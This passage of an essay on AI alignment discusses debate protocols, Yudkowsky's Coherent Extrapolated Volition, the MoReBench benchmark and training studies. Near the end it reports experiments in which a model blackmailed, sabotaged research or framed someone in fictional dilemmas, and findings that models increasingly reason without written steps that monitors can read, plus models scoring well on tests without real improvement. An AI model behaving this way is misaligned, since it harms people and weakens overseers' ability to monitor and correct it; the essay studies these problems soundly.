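Some of the new evidence counts against the claim that lying is harder. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In some versions, one side used jargon, fallacies, extra length or a misleading first impression. These tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The study included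 only those versions that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may contain weaker tricks, though a system trained to win might find stronger ones.

Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Some of this gap may come from the stories themselves, because there were only four and the speaking order never changed within a story. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied conversations with a single AI system and found that arguments for truths and for falsehoods were equally persuasive when people were unsure. Arguments for falsehoods did relatively worse only when people were already confident of the truth, and those people need a debate least.

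### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the argument about prime numbers, the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half of the range to challenge. But real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where.

Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. She and her opponent, Bob, both know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and there is no known quick way to find them. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. If Bob can only guess which, he has a one in ten chance of picking the right range, and after a second division his chance falls to one in a hundred. The judge could run the quick test here too, but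 may have no such test for a long argument about economic policy. Researchers call an argument like Alice's, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find, an *obfuscated argument*. Such arguments also appeared in earlier debates between people, mostly about physics puzzles. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats them as the main way debate could fail to reach the result that a complete examination would.

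*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates that an honest system can win with a realistic amount of computing. But the debaters have to write out the full argument in a form that people could check, which gives up much of the efficiency gain. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the step-by-step division but changes Bob's job from finding the flaw to estimating how likely each claim is to be true.

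1. Alice, the prover, makes a claim, and Bob, the estimator, says how probable it is.
2. Alice divides the claim into a few smaller ones that would settle it. She also says whether Bob's figure was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they are connected (for instance, that exactly one of them is false).
4. These probabilities imply a new figure for the original claim. If it differs from Bob's first figure in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
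5. Alice picks a smaller claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and they repeat the process with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and the payoff depends on how far Bob's figure was from that verdict.

In the example, Bob says that the number is certainly not prime, that exactly one range contains a factor, and that each range has a 90 per cent chance of being empty. These claims are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them. If she then picks a range and says that 90 per cent is too low, the judge can check that range. She gains 0.1 if it is empty, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it isn't, so on average she gains nothing. To gain on average, she would have to know more than Bob about where the factor is. A flaw that neither debater can find therefore no longer gives Alice an advantage, as it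 did under the old rules.

An honest Alice needs protection too, because Bob could give unfairly low probabilities to everything she says. She can keep betting that he is too low, and the stakes rise so that a win at the end outweighs her earlier losses. But this works only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in its smaller claims would be unlikely to overturn the conclusion. Suppose she claims that most of 99 studies support a drug. If 66 do, 17 of those would have to be flawed for her to be wrong. If only 50 do, a single flawed study is enough. Her claim is true in both cases, but she can't count on winning the second, so the protocol rejects some correct arguments to keep out obfuscated ones. The first version of the article defined stability wrongly, which left an error in its main theorem that a July 2026 revision corrected.

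*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the rules. Bob either wins by showing that Alice's argument is too fragile or picks a smaller claim to challenge. If Alice says that two thirds of the studies support the drug when most of them don't, at least a quarter of the studies she relies on don't support it. Each one that Bob picks at random therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her, and ten picks have about a 94 per cent chance. The longer the chain of sub-claims, the more repetitions he needs. In this version honesty is the best strategy on every question, whereas the 2025 guarantee against false claims holds only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better without assuming more about human judgement.

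Both results assume that the human verdict on the smallest claims is correct. If people are usually right about single studies, the protocol can extend that reliability to a conclusion about the whole literature, but it can't correct people's mistakes about the single studies.

### From stories to questions of value

Kenton and colleagues include value judgements among the tasks where people most need methods like debate, because nobody has an answer key for them. Irving and colleagues were more cautious in 2018. They thought someone could reasonably believe that debate works for telling a cat from a dog but doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

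Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates on 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions. They couldn't calculate the judge's accuracy, so they measured persuasiveness. Before the debates, they asked each AI model the question several times in different wordings to find out which side it favoured. Models won more often when they defended the side they favoured, although another AI model rated their arguments for the opposite side as better written. The researchers take the higher win rate as support for the idea that lying is hard. The win rate shows at most that debate favours what the debaters believe, which is useful only if their beliefs are right. Two copies of one model will usually share their moral mistakes, as panels of AI judges share factual ones.

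For accuracy on questions with a key to justify trust on questions of value, the two would have to be alike in several ways.

| What would have to be alike | Questions with a key | Questions of value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A correct answer exists, whoever wins the debate | Yes | Philosophers disagree |
| The debate can end in a point that the judge can check | A quotation, or an input that makes a program fail | Sometimes a fact, often a view about what matters more |
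| Judges are usually right about that last point | Researchers can measure this | Researchers can measure it only where people agree |
| At least one debater knows more than the judge | Certain if the judge can't see the story | Unknown |
| The conclusion survives a few mistakes | Often | Less often, since one fact, such as a lack of consent, may decide the matter |

One reason to extrapolate to moral questions is that much moral disagreement depends on facts and consistency. In an argument about closing a hospital, a debater can show that the nearest alternative is an hour away, or that the other side would never accept the same reasoning about its own town. Noticing that somebody has dodged a question is probably much the same skill whatever the subject. Debate also doesn't have to be very reliable to be worth using, because people already ask single AI systems for advice about what is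 right. In the experiments by Khan, Rahman and Carro and their colleagues, human judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser. Moral questions with agreed answers could provide a partial answer key for testing debate, as agreed disasters do for democracy.

Sceptics can reply that the largest gains came from giving judges evidence that the researchers had hidden. When the judge could see everything, the critic had to be better than the judge at recognising right answers, and nobody knows how to establish that for questions about justice. In the study by Liu and colleagues, people who explained their verdicts by physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. Judges of a debate about how to weigh liberty against equality would have no physical evidence to use. Most judges would also get moral questions with agreed answers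 right without any debate, so a good score on them would show little.

The critics seem to be right about disagreements over what matters most, but the factual and logical parts of a moral question are close enough to what researchers have tested that some extrapolation is reasonable. Researchers could test those parts directly by choosing cases on which nearly everyone agrees once they know all the facts, hiding some of the facts from the judges, and checking whether debate leads the judges to the verdict that informed people give. People with very different moral views could accept those verdicts as the correct answers.

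For the other questions, researchers can look for signs of failure that don't require an answer key. They can swap the order of the speakers, add jargon to one side's arguments, or give the same debate to judges from different countries. If adding jargon moved verdicts on a moral question by nine points, that would be a reason to distrust them whichever side was right. Passing these tests would be less informative than failing them. If people in 1700 had somehow held debates between systems trained on the books of their time, the side defending slavery might have won regardless of the speaking order or style.

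## Moral reflection carried further by AI than people can check

An AI system trained today may contain unnoticed moral errors as serious as the acceptance of slavery in 1700. One proposed remedy is to give an AI the values people would reach after thinking much longer and better than they can now, rather than its developers' values or the public's present ones. The best-known version is AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004).

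### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for A but his *volition* is for B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. His proposal extends this idea to everything people want, and says the AI should act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had grown up further together.

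Knowing more corrects mistakes like Fred's, and thinking faster covers whatever a person would notice after another week of thought. Being closer to the people we would like to be is less obvious. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is doing it because Steve is dangerous. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky wouldn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Growing up together means the AI has to work out how people would influence one another, not only what each would conclude alone.

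None of these features determines what people would conclude. Yudkowsky does not include a bill of rights, because he thinks that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. Instead, he describes a good way of thinking and hopes it leads to good results, much as Estlund does with his model deliberation. But nobody would actually take part in the deliberation Yudkowsky describes, so an AI would have to predict it.

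That could fail either because the AI predicts people's conclusions wrongly or because the conclusions themselves are bad. Yudkowsky takes the second possibility seriously, writing that if only a fifth of humanity turned out to care about fairness, the rest might vote for a rule that lets anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. He also allows that people's wishes after reflection might not fit together at all, in which case the AI should stop instead of forcing an answer.

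### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky's rule is to trust nothing "until you see that it works better than you do". He considers letting the programmers look at the predicted outcome before they commit to it, or appointing a "Last Judge", somebody broad-minded who would look at it and answer only yes or no. He isn't sure whether either is necessary.

Yudkowsky also worries about what such a judge would do. Suppose someone had shown the America of 2000 to Americans in 1800. Abolitionists might have been glad that slavery was gone, but he thinks most of them would have been horrified by interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. He expects that even a very good future would contain something that horrifies us in the same way. A judge who rejected everything that horrified him would therefore block moral progress, but he would not be checking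 the AI if he accepted everything it could justify.

If the judge says no, the programmers could change the procedure and ask again. Yudkowsky would allow about three tries, because anyone who went through sixteen versions looking for one they liked would be choosing the future themselves. A limit also lowers the chance of a mistaken approval. If a judge mistakenly approves 5 per cent of bad outcomes, the chance that it approves at least one is about 14 per cent after three bad outcomes and 56 per cent after sixteen.

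### Whether different starting points converge

People could also test the procedure before it reaches a final outcome. They could start the reflection from different groups, or give the same group the same information in a different order, and compare the conclusions. If one version concludes that factory farming is wrong and another that it is fine, and the question has a single right answer, at least one version has gone wrong. As with Regnault's thermometers, people can detect the error without knowing which version is wrong.

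Yudkowsky gives some reasons to expect agreement. Many disputes rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which more knowledge and thought would remove. Hostile wishes also tend to cancel out, since two peoples who hate each other want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everybody well, so their wishes reinforce each other.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is less confident. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), he examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. This view had been roughly his own best guess, but he doubts that "idealised" picks out a single version. For example, a man who meets a woman who loves the Stoics may move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and start spending time with libertarians. Had he met someone else, he might have ended up with quite different values. The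 difference might remain even if he eventually learned all the facts, because the order in which he learned them could matter.

Even a fully informed person has to decide how much weight to give a simple principle when it clashes with a strong intuition about a particular case. In science we can favour simple theories if simple theories have tended to be true. This justification isn't available on the view Carlsmith is examining, because on that view there is no independent truth about value for a simple principle to match. People are often torn about which kind of reflection to trust as well, so asking them may not settle the matter. Asking their idealised self is circular, like using the best voting system to decide which voting system is best.

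How to interpret divergence therefore depends on what makes moral conclusions correct. If moral questions have answers that don't depend on us, divergence shows that some version of the procedure makes mistakes. If the right answer for a person is whatever they would conclude on reflection, divergence may show that they have no single right answer. Yudkowsky seems fairly relaxed about this, as long as every endpoint is a good place to live. Carlsmith thinks partial agreement may be enough for some purposes, since nearly all idealised versions of a person would agree on some things, such as not devoting themselves to eating bricks. On either account of moral correctness, an AI would be rash to act on one of several divergent conclusions as if it were settled.

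Agreement among the versions is harder to interpret. Carlsmith imagines an idea that takes over every version of a person, whichever route they take to full information, and is still in some sense wrong. A more ordinary worry is that one AI system would predict all the versions, so its errors would appear in every one.

It might help to have the system argue for the opposite conclusion as a control, and see whether people converge on that instead. If it can persuade everyone of either conclusion, their agreement is evidence of its persuasiveness and little else. Carlsmith finds this criterion imperfect. People become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and we don't usually regard that as a defect. A bad idea might also win people over because of its particular content, in which case they would reject the opposite idea and the control wouldn't detect the problem.

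### Whether the original people would endorse the result

Asking the people whose values the AI started from whether they agree with its conclusion doesn't require already knowing the right moral answer, and it gives them a say. How well this works depends on what Yudkowsky calls distance, which is how hard the conclusion would be to explain to them. At a short distance, people readily agree once someone explains the conclusion, as Fred would about box B. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

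At a medium distance, the education itself may be at fault. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel will probably consider it brainwashing, but if she reads it, she will think it opened her eyes. Whether she endorses it depends on when we ask her, and we can't use the book's lack of errors to decide which answer to believe.

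Trusting the person who has finished reflecting to judge the process is worse. If a process made someone care only about making paperclips, she would probably be grateful, because she would think it had taught her how much paperclips matter. Carlsmith objects that a very wide range of processes would pass such a test, and Roxanne's stuck fuel gauge passed her own test for a similar reason.

As his most distant case, Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. It can't explain to him why this is good, except by warily comparing it to happiness, but it tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this being has understood something precious or has simply become an alien.

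People could try to move in small steps, with each version of a person checking only the next, slightly better informed one. Small errors would still accumulate. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of containing an unnoticed mistake, a chain of 100 steps has about a 37 per cent chance of containing none.

Yudkowsky suggests treating warnings and instructions differently. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. He thinks that might be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them. By the end of the essay he was treating such rules mostly as something people might later choose for themselves, not as part of the starting design. The asymmetry seems sensible where doing nothing is safe, but it is less reassuring where the present arrangement is already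 disastrous, because a mistaken warning could keep it in place.

### Starting from an earlier century

Yudkowsky mentions slavery as a practice that once seemed normal and harmless, and he hopes extrapolation would reveal which of our own practices are like it. His example suggests a test for which some of the answers are already known. Researchers could give the procedure the beliefs and values of an earlier century and see whether it reaches conclusions that nearly everyone now accepts.

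Researchers might train a system only on texts written before 1750, have it reflect at length, and then ask it about slavery, torture and the burning of heretics. They would have to hide everything written since, much as experimenters hid a story from the judges of AI debates, because a model trained on even a few later books might simply repeat their conclusions. Even then, the system might only have to recognise a good argument that somebody else had made, since a group of Quakers in Pennsylvania had already condemned slavery in 1688.

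It also matters whose values the procedure starts from. Yudkowsky wants to include everyone alive, which in 1750 would include enslaved people, who already objected to slavery. The procedure might reach the right conclusion just because it counted them. A harder test would start from the slaveholders' values alone.

Even a perfect score might prove little, because there are few such questions and they resemble one another. A procedure that is right 74 per cent of the time would get ten unrelated questions all right about one time in twenty, so ten out of ten would be fairly good evidence that a procedure is more reliable than that. But many of the best-known moral changes consist of extending concern to people who had been left out. If the ten questions amount to only two unrelated ones, a procedure that is right just 22 per cent of the time would also get a perfect score about one time in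 twenty.

A more serious objection is that we would be using our own values as the answer key. A procedure that started from the values of 1750 and reached values better than ours would lose marks for it. A slaveholder in 1800 who ran the same test on the values of 1500 would have marked down a procedure that condemned slavery and approved one that stopped at his own views. We may be making the same mistake about animals, or about something nobody has thought of.

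The test is still useful because, unlike Roxanne's record, it can come out badly. If a procedure still defended slavery after that reflection, we would have good reason not to trust it with our own values. We also don't have to score the procedure on everything we now believe. Our confidence that slavery is wrong rests partly on evidence that its defenders ignored, including what enslaved people said about their lives, and people with very different moral theories share that confidence.

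High scores can be misleading, though, because a procedure that shares our errors can score higher without being more reliable. Suppose that 90 per cent of the answers in our key are right, and that a procedure is also right 90 per cent of the time, with errors unrelated to ours. On yes-or-no questions, it would agree with the key 82 per cent of the time. A procedure that copied all our errors and made no others would be equally reliable but would agree with the key 100 per cent of the time.

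### Marking the reasoning instead of the verdict

Since people disagree about moral verdicts, some researchers have tried to grade the reasoning that leads to them. *MoReBench* (2025) is a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with its own marking scheme. In some, a person asks for advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend cooked. In others, the AI has to act. For example, a research agent could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

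The researchers recruited 53 people with training in moral philosophy to write the schemes. About 64 per cent had doctorates, and 83 per cent came from the United States, Britain or Canada. Each scheme has at least 20 criteria, and the schemes contain 23,018 criteria in total. A second expert reviewed every scheme. The experts weighted each criterion from 3 (critically important) to −3 (a critical fault).

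Suppose a scheme had only four criteria, with weights of 3, 2, 2 and −3, where the negative weight marks a fault. A response that met the first two criteria and avoided the fault would get 8 of 10 points. Another AI model decides which criteria a response has met. Its agreement with human experts was about 76 out of 100 in its worst category.

The table shows how 14 models did on the working they wrote before their final answers. (These are the averages of the individual results; the article's text gives somewhat lower figures.)

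| What the criteria assess | Share of all criteria | Share satisfied, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing the relevant considerations | 39% | 53% |
| Reasoning clearly | 13% | 54% |
| Weighing considerations against each other | 24% | 48% |
| Helping the person decide what to do | 16% | 50% |
| Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 8% | 81% |

The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best systems can do now. The scores were almost unrelated to the same models' scores in mathematics and coding, where questions have an answer key, and this result may hold for longer.

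### Answers hidden in the marking scheme

The marking schemes should reward good reasoning whichever verdict it supports. To check this, the researchers chose 30 of the dilemmas and had one group of experts write good essays for randomly assigned conclusions and another group write good essays for the opposite conclusions. The two sets of essays averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be chance. The schemes also distinguished between essays that the experts had written to be poor, middling or good.

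But comparing these averages is a weak test of neutrality. Suppose every scheme gave 0.2 more to essays for whichever conclusion the scheme's writer preferred. Because the researchers assigned conclusions at random, about half the essays in each group would have received the bonus, and the averages would still have been about equal. A better test would be whether the scores of the two essays on each dilemma differ by more than those of two good essays for the same conclusion usually do.

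There are also more direct reasons to think the schemes contain moral answers. Nearly a quarter of the criteria concern the outcome. One kind penalises illegal advice. In the United States in the 1850s, a model would have lost marks under such a criterion for advising someone to help a person escape from slavery, which was a federal crime.

Even listing the relevant considerations involves moral judgement. One model lost marks for overlooking the patients in a dilemma about using AI in mental health care. Hardly anybody would object to that, but a marking scheme written in 1750 might have required responses to mention a slaveholder's financial loss without requiring any mention of the person he owned. Weighting the considerations also involves moral judgement, since people who agree on the list often disagree about how much each item matters.

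A companion set of 150 dilemmas avoids some of this by telling the model which moral theory to use. A marker then needs to know only what the theory implies about a case, not whether it is right, so people who reject the theory can still accept the marking. Models scored highest when reasoning from Kant's ethics (66 per cent on average) and Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism (65), and lowest with David Gauthier's theory of morality as a bargain (57). This method doesn't help when the theories disagree and the model has to choose between them.

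Marking the steps is still more useful than this may suggest. As with Estlund's condition about recognising good reasons, people who disagree about a verdict can often agree that a piece of reasoning is bad, for example because it ignores somebody who would obviously be harmed.

### Raising the score

Once a test exists, developers can train models to do well on it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the effects of such training. Its tests put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of them. Training it on about 10,000 similar cases in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate to 15 per cent. The rate fell to about 3 per cent when the training examples also showed the AI giving ethical reasons for its choice.

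This kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits covering other situations, so a developer who saw only those figures would wrongly think the problem nearly solved. Training the model to advise *people* with ethical dilemmas worked better. It improved the test scores just as much with a small fraction of the data, although the examples were quite unlike the test, and the model also did better on the audits.

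*MoReBench* keeps half of its dilemmas private, which should stop models from memorising the answers. The result in *Teaching Claude Why* suggests this may not be enough, because the private dilemmas are of the same kind as the public ones. A model could learn to write essays that score well without getting any better at moral questions elsewhere. To check for this, researchers would need tests of a different kind from anything the developers trained on.

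Two models with the same final training may still differ in ways that a test misses. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents describing different sets of values, then gave them identical training in good behaviour. The models could then generalise from the same training to different values. This matters for extrapolated volition because such differences would appear in cases well beyond those anyone has checked, which is where it aims to carry reflection.

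### Reasons the model didn't write down

Grading the steps also assumes that the written steps produced the conclusion. The *MoReBench* results already gave some reason to doubt this. The largest model did not get the highest uncorrected score in any of the five model families. The researchers suggest that larger models do more of their reasoning internally, while smaller ones have to write it out and so meet more of the criteria. After a correction for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families. For some commercial models, the researchers could see only a summary of the reasoning.

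Models have since become much better at reasoning without writing their reasoning down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties people rely on to monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

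AISI measures, among other things, how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve with no written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only problems that would take about six minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study from OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues found that models reason better without written steps as their basic training improves. They expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable.

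In mathematics, we can trust a proof without knowing how the model found it, because anyone can check it line by line. Moral arguments usually can't be checked this way. In the *MoReBench* experiment, experts wrote essays for opposite conclusions that scored about equally well, though at most one of each pair of conclusions could have been right if the question had a single answer. If a model can also write a good essay for either side, the quality of its essay doesn't tell us whether it chose the right one. We would want to know what made it choose that side, which it may not have written down.

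Examiners can test whether a model's verdict depends on the reasons it gives by changing the facts. Suppose a model argues that a hospital may share its patients' records because the patients agreed to it. The examiner can present the case again but say that the patients did not agree. If the model reaches the same verdict with a new, equally polished argument, its verdict probably didn't depend on the patients' agreement. One person can do this for a short argument. For a chain of reflection with thousands of steps, she would need another AI to decide which facts to change, and would then have to check whether that AI had chosen well.
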